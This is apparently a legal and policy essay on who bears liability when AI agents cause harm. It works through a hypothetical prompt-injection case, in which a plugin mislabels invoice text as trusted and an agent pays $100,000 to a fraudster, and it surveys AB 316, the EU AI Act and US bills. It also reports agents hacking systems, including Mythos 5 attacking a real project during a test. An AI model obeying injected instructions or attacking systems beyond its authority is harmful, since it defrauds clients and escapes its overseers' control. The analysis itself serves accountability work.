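Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market debut that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of rogue agents and that the legal framework for such claims is uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The company also raised doubts about how far contracts would protect it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

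Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's public filing in October (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The warning is therefore poor evidence that large claims are likely. But a company that writes its own liability caps has an interest in sounding confident about the caps, so its doubts deserve some weight.

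### Who bears the $100,000?

Suppose the accounting firm and its client are in an American state that follows these general rules.

The client's best claim is against the firm. The firm held the client's money and had to handle it with the care of a competent accountant, both under their contract and as a professional. Many states exempt professional negligence from the economic loss rule. Giving a program unrestricted access to that money, with nobody checking payments to new accounts, very probably falls short of that standard of care. The firm can't escape liability by blaming its software, but its own engagement letter may cap what it owes, and that cap can bind the client, who signed the letter.

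A negligence claim against the harness maker would be reasonable on the facts, but the economic loss rule would probably defeat it. Delta's argument for avoiding the rule requires a separate duty, which is hard to find here. The model provider and the plugin's maintainer could rely on the same rule.

The bank probably owes nothing either. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank that follows a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can usually treat a business's payment order as valid, and the firm gave the agent its login. The firm should still call the bank at once, because the bank may be able to freeze the money before the fraudster moves it.

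If the firm repays the client, it can try to recover the money from its suppliers. The open-source licences on the harness and plugin provide no compensation, and the model provider's liability cap would limit recovery to $2,400. Unless an insurer pays, the firm would bear at least $97,600 of the loss, though it wrote none of the software that failed.

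## How should a loss be divided among several parties at fault?

The accounting firm, the harness maker, the plugin's maintainer and the model provider may all have contributed to the theft of the client's $100,000 by being careless. The economic loss rule would probably protect most of them. But the rule wouldn't apply if an agent had injured someone, so courts will sometimes have to divide a loss among everyone at fault. Suppose the client gets past the rule and sues all four.

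### Which faults count as causes?

A careless party owes nothing unless its carelessness caused the harm. Courts normally apply the but-for test, under which carelessness is a cause if the harm would not have happened had that party been careful. *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), Massachusetts's standard jury instruction, doesn't require a fault to be the only or largest cause, as long as it was necessary for the harm to occur.

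All four faults probably pass the test, because correcting any one of them would have stopped the payment, so the test cannot rank them.

The test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the loss, as when two plugins by different authors both pass on the invoice's text as trusted. Applied literally, the test would hold neither author responsible.

Courts faced this problem long ago in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, the railway blamed independent fires of unknown origin for the damage to the plaintiff's property. The court treated the railway as a cause even if another fire would have done the same damage. The case has stood for this principle for generations, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. The Massachusetts instruction gives a similar example. Two campers leave fires burning, and the fires merge and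 destroy a hunting lodge. Each camper is a cause because either fire alone would have destroyed the lodge. Otherwise, Massachusetts's highest court requires the but-for test. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), it abandoned the looser "substantial factor" test as unnecessarily confusing.

Sometimes a party's fault is neither necessary for the loss nor enough to cause it alone. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives the example of three people who push a car over a cliff when two could have managed it. Under the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), a party is a cause if it belongs to some group whose faults were together enough to cause the loss, but would not have been enough without that party's fault. Each of the three people is therefore a cause. The same problem would arise if a harness trusted any text approved by two of its three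 plugins, and all three wrongly approved the same text.

These exceptions affect safety as well as fairness. Suppose each of the two plugin authors could correct the label for $50, and either flaw alone would cause an expected loss of $2,000. If one author is careful, the other will be the sole cause of any loss and so has a good reason to be careful too. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that care by everyone is therefore a stable outcome, even under a literal but-for test. Lando and Schweizer show that carelessness by everyone can also be stable, because an author who expects the other flaw to remain can save the $50, knowing that the test will excuse them both.

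They prefer to divide such losses by the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what a party's fault adds to the loss over every combination of careful and careless parties. With two plugins, each author would bear half. In the invoice case, where all four faults were necessary for the loss, each party would bear $25,000. The method does not account for how careless each party was, which American juries are usually asked to consider.

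### Dividing the $100,000 by fault

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose it assigns 40% to the plugin's author (here the new maintainer), 30% to the harness maker, 20% to the firm and 10% to the model provider. The client did nothing wrong, and the author has no money.

Several liability makes each party responsible only for its own share. The client collects $60,000 and never sees the author's $40,000.

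Joint and several liability lets the client collect the whole $100,000 from any one of the four, even the model provider. Whoever pays can then seek contribution, which is repayment of the others' shares. If the court also reallocates the insolvent author's share in proportion to fault, the other three divide the loss 30:20:10.

| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability with reallocation |
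|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin's author | 40% | $0 (owes $40,000) | $0 |
| Harness maker | 30% | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Accounting firm | 20% | $20,000 | $33,333 |
| Model provider | 10% | $10,000 | $16,667 |
| **Client receives** | | **$60,000** | **$100,000** |

The rules on contribution can matter as much as the main rule. If the model provider paid the client first and no reallocation followed, it could recover $30,000 from the harness maker and $20,000 from the firm, leaving it to pay $50,000, five times its share. In Alabama it would usually bear the whole $100,000, because the state generally allows no contribution between wrongdoers.

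*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, lists seven states with pure joint and several liability and 14 with pure several liability, including Florida. The other 29 use a mixture. Many of these make a party jointly liable only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, commonly 50% or 51%. No party in the invoice case reaches that, so the client could be back to $60,000. These thresholds suit agents badly, because the more suppliers an agent has, the less likely any of them is to have half the fault.

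The usual argument for joint liability, as the law firm Kennedys puts it, is that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is more unfair than burdening a minor wrongdoer who can afford it. Opponents reply that a company 1% at fault may have to pay 100% of the damages, an example from 2011 testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly. Both outcomes are unfair, but the client had no way to avoid the loss, while the model provider could at least have tested its model. Reallocation also makes the opponents' objection much weaker, because a party 1% at fault pays everything only if all the others are insolvent.

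Minnesota has a compromise rule for defective products. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Apportionment of Damages*, a share that can't be collected from someone in the chain of manufacture and distribution goes to the others in that chain, not to the victim or to at-fault parties outside it. If a court treated the three software suppliers as one chain, the author's $40,000 would fall on the harness maker and the model provider in the ratio 30:10, bringing their totals to $60,000 and $20,000. The firm would still pay $20,000. A Minnesota Supreme Court ruling restricted reallocation in other cases but left the product rule unchanged, according to Foley Mansfield's *Minnesota Supreme Court Confirms Reallocation of Damages*.

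If the firm repays the client and sues its suppliers, its own fault can affect how much it recovers. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report on harm from AI agents, Haykel (2025) counts four states and the District of Columbia where a claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. In most other states, the firm's 20% share of the fault would only reduce its claim, though its contracts might still prevent it from recovering the rest.

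All these sums depend on percentages of fault, and a jury needs some way to set them. Srinivasan, in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, warns that courts will have no basis for dividing fault among agents from different companies unless someone has recorded the exchanges between them. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points to the American Superfund scheme for cleaning up toxic waste, under which contributors must show that they owe less. That rule would suit cases involving AI agents quite well, because the suppliers usually have better records than the victim.

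### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

How courts divide a loss affects who tries to prevent future losses. Many economists would therefore put liability on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, called the "cheapest cost avoider."

Suppose the firm faces a 2% chance each year of losing $100,000, which is an expected loss of $2,000. Four precautions are available.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Expected loss removed | Total cost if used alone |
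|---|---|---|---|
| Harness asks for confirmation | $100 | 80% | $500 |
| Author fixes the plugin | $50 | 60% | $850 |
| Provider trains the model better | $500 | 50% | $1,500 |
| Firm reviews every payment | $900 | 90% | $1,100 |

The confirmation step is the best single choice because it has the lowest total, counting the cost of the precaution plus the loss that remains. The firm's review prevents the most fraud and the plugin fix costs the least, but both have higher totals.

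Now assume the effects are independent, so each precaution removes the same fraction of whatever loss the others leave. The confirmation step and the plugin fix together cost:

$100 + $50 + ($2,000 × 0.2 × 0.4) = $310

No other combination is cheaper. Adding the model training would cost $500 and prevent another $80 of losses, and adding the firm's review would cost $900 and prevent another $144.

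So the cheapest avoider is two parties, one of whom has no money and little to fear from a lawsuit. The harness maker can solve that problem by paying for the plugin fix or writing it. If the harness maker is liable for the whole loss, it has a reason to take both precautions. If the firm is liable and can't change the software, its best option is to review every payment, which brings the total to $1,100.

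#### When nobody knows the numbers

All of these figures are guesses, but some errors matter more than others. Employees often approve requests without reading them, so the confirmation step may remove much less than 80% of the loss. The plugin fix leaves $800 of expected loss and the confirmation step costs $100, so the step is still worth adding if it removes more than 12.5% of that $800.

Other errors would change the answer.

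- The two precautions might not be independent. If employees would refuse every fraudulent payment that the plugin fix prevents, the fix adds nothing and the confirmation step should be used alone, for $500.
- Better training helps all of a provider's customers. If its cost came to $50 per customer instead of $500, adding it would reduce the total from $310 to $280.
- A firm that moved much more money would have more to lose. Once the expected loss passed $12,500 a year, the firm's own review would be worth adding.

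A court that applies Learned Hand's formula has to estimate such numbers itself. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes that the court instead ask which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The court can then hold that party liable and let it make the comparison. In the invoice case, that party is probably the harness maker, which can test different defaults and change them for every customer.

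Haykel argues that AI developers can often prevent losses at the lowest cost because they control a system's design and safety measures, while users lack the expertise. This is a fair argument against putting all the liability on the firm. But "developers" includes both the harness maker and the model provider, and in this example, putting the liability on the provider would cost the most.

Liability rules also affect how much people use agents. Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* points out that a party who must pay for every accident considers both how carefully to act and how often. Under negligence, a careful party pays nothing, so it has no reason to consider the accidents that happen despite its care. A firm that took every reasonable precaution could let its agent pay ten times as many invoices, and the extra losses would fall on its clients.

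### Control, profit, knowledge and the power to refuse

Control, as well as efficiency, can be a reason to make someone pay. Blycha and colleagues would assign liability for a failure in one layer of an AI system to whoever controls that layer, as identified in a register. This works well when a single part has failed. In the invoice case, it identifies four parties but not what share of the loss each should bear. It also doesn't clearly show who should pay when every part works as intended but the combination is dangerous.

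Hilbert tries to grade responsibility by how specifically each party intended the kind of result that occurred, and by what it knew or should have known. A model's developer is like the maker of a many-sided die, who chooses the die but not how a particular roll lands, and who should answer for foreseeable bad rolls. A deployer chooses where to use the model and with what safeguards. This helps explain why the provider deserves some of the blame for one bad payment and the firm deserves more, but not why the shares should be 10% and 20%. Hilbert lists the division among suppliers as one of the gaps still to be filled.

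Knowledge is a better guide to blame than control alone, because a company that ignored a warning deserves more blame than one that never received a warning. But a rule based only on actual knowledge would reward companies for not looking for faults. The usual legal standard, "knew or should have known", avoids most of that problem.

It also seems fair that those who profit from a risk should pay for it. This would spare the unpaid plugin author and shift more of the loss to the model provider, but the firm profits too, by saving an employee's time. How much a party profits is also a poor guide to whether it was careless. If the provider paid most of the loss because it earned the most, the harness maker would have less reason to add a confirmation step.

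Ability to pay has the same weakness. American courts generally, and sensibly, treat it as irrelevant when jurors decide who was at fault. It matters later, when one party's share can't be collected.

Under Burgess's downstream principle, whoever accepts a component's output is responsible for it, which would put most of the loss on the harness maker and the firm. On this view, users who agree to a tool's terms also accept most of its risk, except for serious bugs. The principle is much more convincing for the harness maker, which could have tested the plugin's labels, than for the firm, which saw only a list of payments.

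A reasonable compromise is to set the shares by control and knowledge, then assign an insolvent party's share to whoever brought that party into the arrangement. The harness maker chose to ship the author's plugin. The model provider had no dealings with the author, and the firm may not have known the plugin existed. The harness maker should therefore cover the author's unpaid $40,000, bringing its total to $70,000, while the firm pays $20,000 and the provider $10,000. Similarly, the European directive makes a company liable for a volunteer's component that it builds into its product. If volunteers also made the harness, this solution fails, and proportional reallocation is probably the next best option.

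### Many hands and the nearest human

Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems responsible for it, and AI agents make this problem worse. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that responsibility should extend beyond the company that trained the model to the many people whose judgment is reflected in it. This is a fair description of how a model comes to behave as it does, but it is unworkable as a way to compensate anyone, because a court can't collect a few cents each from thousands of contributors.

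The opposite mistake is to blame the human operator closest to the failure, even if they had little control over the automated system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they can absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. At the accounting firm, that would be the employee who told the agent to pay the invoices.

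A confirmation step can shift blame to an employee who had little chance of spotting the fraud. If the harness shows only "Pay $100,000? Yes/No", the employee can't see that the account number came from a suspicious invoice. The step would prevent little fraud, but the harness maker could cite the click as proof that a human approved the payment. A useful confirmation would show the account number, where it came from and that the firm had never paid it before.

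*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where blame goes when people can't assign it to the AI. 199 Americans acted as jurors in written cases where generative AI had contributed to a harm. They first divided fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again.

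About 36% of participants blamed the AI at least once. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, at least some of that blame later moved to the user or the victim instead of the company. Some of this shift was arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After the researchers allowed for that, 26 of 95 judgments still shifted extra blame to the user or the victim.

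One participant had assigned 15% of the fault to the AI. Once the AI could no longer be assigned fault, the victim's share rose from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, while the company's fell from 40% to 30%. On a $100,000 loss, that would cost the victim another $15,000 under ordinary comparative fault. Participants read short descriptions online on their own, whereas a real jury would hear lawyers and discuss the case. Still, the results suggest that the company behind an AI can benefit when people see the AI as independent.

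Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect the client if jurors blamed the firm too much and the firm couldn't pay. It wouldn't help if jurors blamed the client, because a victim's own share of the fault still reduces the award.

### Compensation funds and safe harbours

A no-fault fund pays victims without determining who was to blame, which avoids the argument over shares. The American vaccine injury programme, funded by a tax on each dose, has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Hilbert notes that about 60% of its awards come from settlements reached without the government finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Haykel suggests testing such a fund for agents that handle money, where it could cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum size. The accounting firm's client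 would benefit greatly, because a fund could pay for purely financial losses that tort law excludes.

The strongest objection to a shared fund is that companies may be less careful if it pays for their mistakes. Suppose the fund covered only the share of each loss that victims couldn't collect, always 40%. Its expected cost for the accounting firm would be $800 a year with no precautions and $64 with the confirmation step and the plugin fix. If every harness maker paid the same fee regardless of precautions, spending the $150 wouldn't lower any maker's fee. The fund would have to charge careful companies less, and nobody yet has enough data on agent failures to set those fees well.

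The American oil spill fund deals with this partly by paying victims when the polluter can't or won't, then trying to recover the money from the polluter. That keeps some pressure on companies that can pay. But the rest of the industry would still have to cover the share of a plugin author with no money.

Safe harbours protect developers from some lawsuits if they meet certain safety or transparency conditions. In 2025 California's SB 813 proposed giving developers certified by a private body a defence against injury and property claims. The federal RISE Act proposed protecting developers from claims over their AI's errors when licensed professionals used it, as long as the developers published detailed documentation and weren't reckless. The professionals would remain fully responsible.

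Haykel's most serious objection is that the science of making AI reliable is too immature to justify such protection. A certificate may be out of date within weeks, and certifiers who need developers' business may compete by being lenient. If the RISE Act's protection extended to accountants, it could also make them take the legal blame for a model whose training they can't inspect.

A narrower safe harbour would be easier to defend. Haykel describes one that protects a developer only against claims by customers who agreed to use its product, so outsiders could still sue. In the invoice case, the firm would lose little because its contract already limits its claim against the model provider to $2,400. The client could still sue the provider for the provider's share of the loss.

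## Which new rules assign responsibility for agents?

The rules that would divide the client's $100,000 all predate AI agents. Lawmakers have since begun to write rules specifically for AI, but of the main ones on responsibility, only California's AB 316 and Article 25 of the EU AI Act are law, and Article 25 won't apply until December 2027. Singapore and the US standards agency NIST have produced voluntary guidance. The rest are bills and drafts in the US Congress, and any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

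### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) lists cases where AI had coaxed children into self-harm among Krell's reasons for writing the bill. She seems to have had chatbots in mind more than agents that pay bills.

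The law leaves every other defence in place. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or company. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences (California Legislature, 2025).

Suppose the accounting firm's client sues the model provider in California. AB 316 bars the provider from arguing that the model made the payment on its own initiative. The provider can still argue that the plugin's false label caused the payment, that the firm deserves most of the blame, or that nobody could have foreseen the model obeying this instruction. The last argument is very close to the barred one, but the provider would have to support it with evidence, which is hard to do for an attack as well known as prompt injection.

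The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may not change many outcomes, because the defence it bars was already weak. Air Canada, for example, failed when it tried to blame its chatbot. AB 316 also creates no new claim, so the client would still have to prove carelessness or a defect and overcome the economic loss rule.

AB 316 bars any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This seems to answer Srinivasan's objection that the law doesn't specify which company loses that defence when three companies' agents interact. But each company can still blame the others, and AB 316 doesn't help courts divide the fault.

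Harness makers probably count as AI developers under this law. An invoice plugin that just copies text out of a file may not be AI, because the definition covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs.

### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems but doesn't compensate victims. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, most duties fall on the "provider", including testing, documentation and incident reports. Article 25 determines who the provider is when a system passes through several companies. A downstream company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

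- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

A recruitment agency that took a general-purpose agent and set it to rank job applicants would fall under the last of these. The agent's original provider would no longer be the provider of that system, but would have to give the agency the necessary information and technical access. The original provider can avoid that duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so harness makers have an incentive to include this in their terms.

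Article 25 also comes closer than any other law discussed here to giving plugin authors a duty. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it that sets out what information and help the supplier will give. The requirement doesn't cover tools, services or components published under a free and open-source licence, except general-purpose models, so a volunteer's open-source invoice plugin would be exempt.

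A written agreement also requires the parties to know about each other in advance. Srinivasan points out that an agent can choose another company's tool while running, so the deployer may never learn which tools the agent used on its behalf.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. One of its examples is a Claude agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Neither running a shop nor paying invoices is on the high-risk list, so Article 25 would not apply to either agent even after the postponed rules take effect in December 2027 and August 2028.

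One supply-chain duty already applies to ordinary agents. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on their models, with an exception for some open-source models. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such duties are enough, because agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know. The invoice case supports their view, because the harness maker could not have learned from even excellent model documentation that a plugin was mislabelling text.

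### Why the EU withdrew its AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims who sue for negligence. These victims often can't show how a company's negligence affected what an AI system did. Under the proposal, a victim who proved that a company had negligently breached a relevant duty could ask the court to presume that link, if it was reasonably likely. The victim would still have to prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage.

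Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They would not have had this power for other systems, such as the accounting firm's agent, and the presumption would have applied to those systems only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. The European Parliament and national governments both had to approve the text, and some governments had never wanted it. The announcement also came during a wider effort to cut regulation, in the same week that US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules at a summit in Paris. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of favouring big technology companies.

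Industry groups had argued that the revised Product Liability Directive made the proposal unnecessary, which is roughly true for a deleted photo album, but the directive doesn't cover the client's $100,000. The withdrawn proposal would have applied to any loss that national law already compensates, so it might have helped a client in France, where the law generally allows claims for money lost through carelessness. It probably wouldn't have helped a client in Germany, because German law mostly doesn't allow such claims.

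### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

Singapore's January 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI was the first government framework written for agents, according to Srinivasan. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It advises these organisations to limit an agent's access before it starts work, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and train the people who use it. It also advises them to settle responsibilities with their suppliers, for instance by contract.

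An accounting firm that followed this advice would very likely have prevented the theft by restricting the bank login or requiring approval for new accounts. The advice on contracts is less useful to a firm whose harness and plugin came from strangers under an open-source licence. Singapore calls the framework a living document, so later versions may add more advice on such cases.

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Srinivasan reports that agent identity and authentication are a core research priority of the initiative, and that a NIST concept paper discusses how to adapt existing identity standards to agents. An agent often acts with its user's login. If the agent had its own credentials, the firm's bank could tell that a program had sent the payment and apply a lower limit.

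Standards like these could supply the evidence that courts need, though they don't make anyone liable. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published a common format for recording an agent's actions and tool calls. Srinivasan argues that a law is still needed to make companies use such tools. She wants a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She also suggests that lawmakers could presume that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible.

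These are good ideas, but a rule on handoffs between agents should also cover calls to plugins. The accounting firm had one agent and one faulty plugin, so a rule limited to handoffs would not have required anyone to record the false label.

### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would create a federal product liability claim for AI. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. They would also be strictly liable for products that are defective and unreasonably dangerous.

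The bill defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury". This would be the biggest improvement for the client in any of these proposals, because it would allow a product claim for the $100,000.

The bill also has by far the widest definitions. An AI system is any software or tool that can make or facilitate decisions or actions using "algorithmic or computational methods", which would probably include a harness and could include an invoice plugin. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for their own use or someone else's. The definition doesn't require a business or a sale, so the unpaid maintainer of a plugin could be strictly liable for a stranger's lost money. Unlike American product liability law and the European directive, the bill doesn't spare hobbyists, and many volunteers would have good reason to delete their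 plugins if it passed unchanged.

A deployer, by contrast, would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Using the product as the developer intended would count as neither. Otherwise, if the deployer asked to be dismissed from the lawsuit, the court would have to dismiss it as long as the developer was in the lawsuit and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

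That arrangement works for one developer and one deployer, but the accounting firm relies on a model provider with plenty of money, a harness maker that may have very little and a plugin maintainer with none. The bill refers throughout to "the developer", so it isn't clear whether the firm could leave the case because the model provider is solvent or would have to stay because the plugin maintainer is not.

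Under the bill, a developer and deployer who are both at fault may each be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Limiting joint liability to each party's own portion seems to defeat its purpose. The bill's stated scope also includes harm to businesses, but it lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue, so PocketOS, which lost its database, might not be able to.

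Developers couldn't unreasonably limit their liability in contracts with deployers, so the model provider's $2,400 cap might not be enforceable. States could keep stronger protections.

A 2026 draft from Senator Blackburn's office contains a title whose headings closely match those of the AI LEAD Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm.

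### The bills that followed the break-ins

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models prompted new proposals. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Hawley called for technology companies to be liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators of both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

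The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of agents liable for hacking incidents. The bill would fill a gap for companies like Hugging Face, but it wouldn't help the accounting firm's client, because the agent used a login the firm had given it and didn't break into anything.

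A week later, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm.

The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. When the sponsors announced their plans, they emphasised incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Penalties normally go to the government, so the liability rule matters more to victims.

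Much would depend on how a final law defined an unintended action. Neither the model provider nor the accounting firm intended to pay a fraudster, but the model followed instructions in the text it was given. A court could treat the payment as an unintended action against the client, or as an ordinary payment that the firm's own system had allowed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem with a blueprint for governing frontier AI. It argued that liability for severe harm would give the blueprint's other duties consequences, but that the blueprint stated this liability only as a principle and left others to develop a workable standard.

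Two rival bills, Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, also focus on developers of advanced models. Hashim and colleagues describe a liability regime only in the SAFE draft. Most of that draft's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law.

### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants developers to pay and has written template bills for US states to adopt. One would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability along the supply chain.

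A bill proposed by the Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It goes further than AB 316 because a developer also couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The institute argues that strict liability gives developers a powerful reason to make models safe before release. According to its summary, the bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability. Otherwise, a large provider could shift the cost to customers who can't inspect how its models were trained.

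Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would put more of the responsibility on the professionals who use AI. VentureBeat (2025) called its safe harbour a "conditional liability shield", and the U.S. Senate text preserves state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The argument for this approach is that professionals know the client and the job. If an accounting firm connects a model to a bank account with no payment limit, the model's provider can't see that, but the firm could set a limit in minutes.

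Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, take a middle position, at least for regulated businesses such as banks. The business using the AI would remain primarily responsible, while its suppliers would share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Reed and colleagues also cite a United Nations model law on automated contracts, which makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

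The recent break-ins don't settle this argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly running their own models and would have been responsible under either rule, as developer or as deployer. The UK AI Security Institute's test is more useful because Anthropic developed the model, Mythos 5, and the institute ran it. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the test. Anthropic had released a model unusually willing to do harm, but the institute had given it internet access, switched off its cybersecurity filters and written misleading prompts. A rule that made only one of them pay would ignore the other's contribution.

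For assembled agents, it is usually easier for the victim to sue the deployer first, but that only works if the deployer can pay and can then recover a fair share from its suppliers. The AI LEAD Act instead has the victim sue the developers first, and brings in the deployer mainly when the developers can't pay.

### Who is still missing?

The table compares the main instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

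| Instrument | Status | Parties it names | Harness makers and plugin authors | Repair, disclosure or payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Law | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Harness makers probably, many plugin authors probably not | Payment, by removing one defence |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Law, applies from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems, their suppliers and downstream companies that alter such systems | Yes for high-risk systems, but free and open-source components are exempt | Disclosure between suppliers |
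| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Mainly deployers | Mostly through the deployer's contracts | Mainly prevention |
| NIST's agent standards | Guidance in development | Organisations that build or run agents | If they choose to adopt it | None directly, but better evidence |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill | Developers and deployers | Yes, apparently including volunteers | Payment |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Bill | Developers and operators of agents | Depends on who counts as a developer | Payment and punishment, for hacking |
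| CLAIM Act | Draft | AI developers | Depends on who counts as a developer | Payment |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Only if they also develop frontier models | Disclosure and payment |

If the client sued in California today, only AB 316 among these rules would help, by stopping the firm and the model provider from blaming the agent's autonomy. In the EU, Article 25 would not apply. The AI LEAD Act would give the client a claim for the full $100,000, but partly by making an unpaid plugin maintainer liable for a debt they could never pay.

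None of the instruments clearly covers the registry that distributed the plugin and could have shown that it had changed hands. Even the AI LEAD Act applies to those who make, own or operate an AI system, and a registry only hosts other people's systems. The bill's wording is so broad that a court might treat a registry's trending list as an AI system, but its sponsors are very unlikely to have intended that. The instruments also don't cover the plugin's original author if the false label first appeared after the handover.

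These liability rules also wouldn't require anyone to correct the label. The Cyber Resilience Act will require a commercial harness maker to do so from December 2027. But if volunteers maintain both the harness and the plugin, the client could win the whole $100,000 under the AI LEAD Act while other firms kept using the same faulty code to open invoices.
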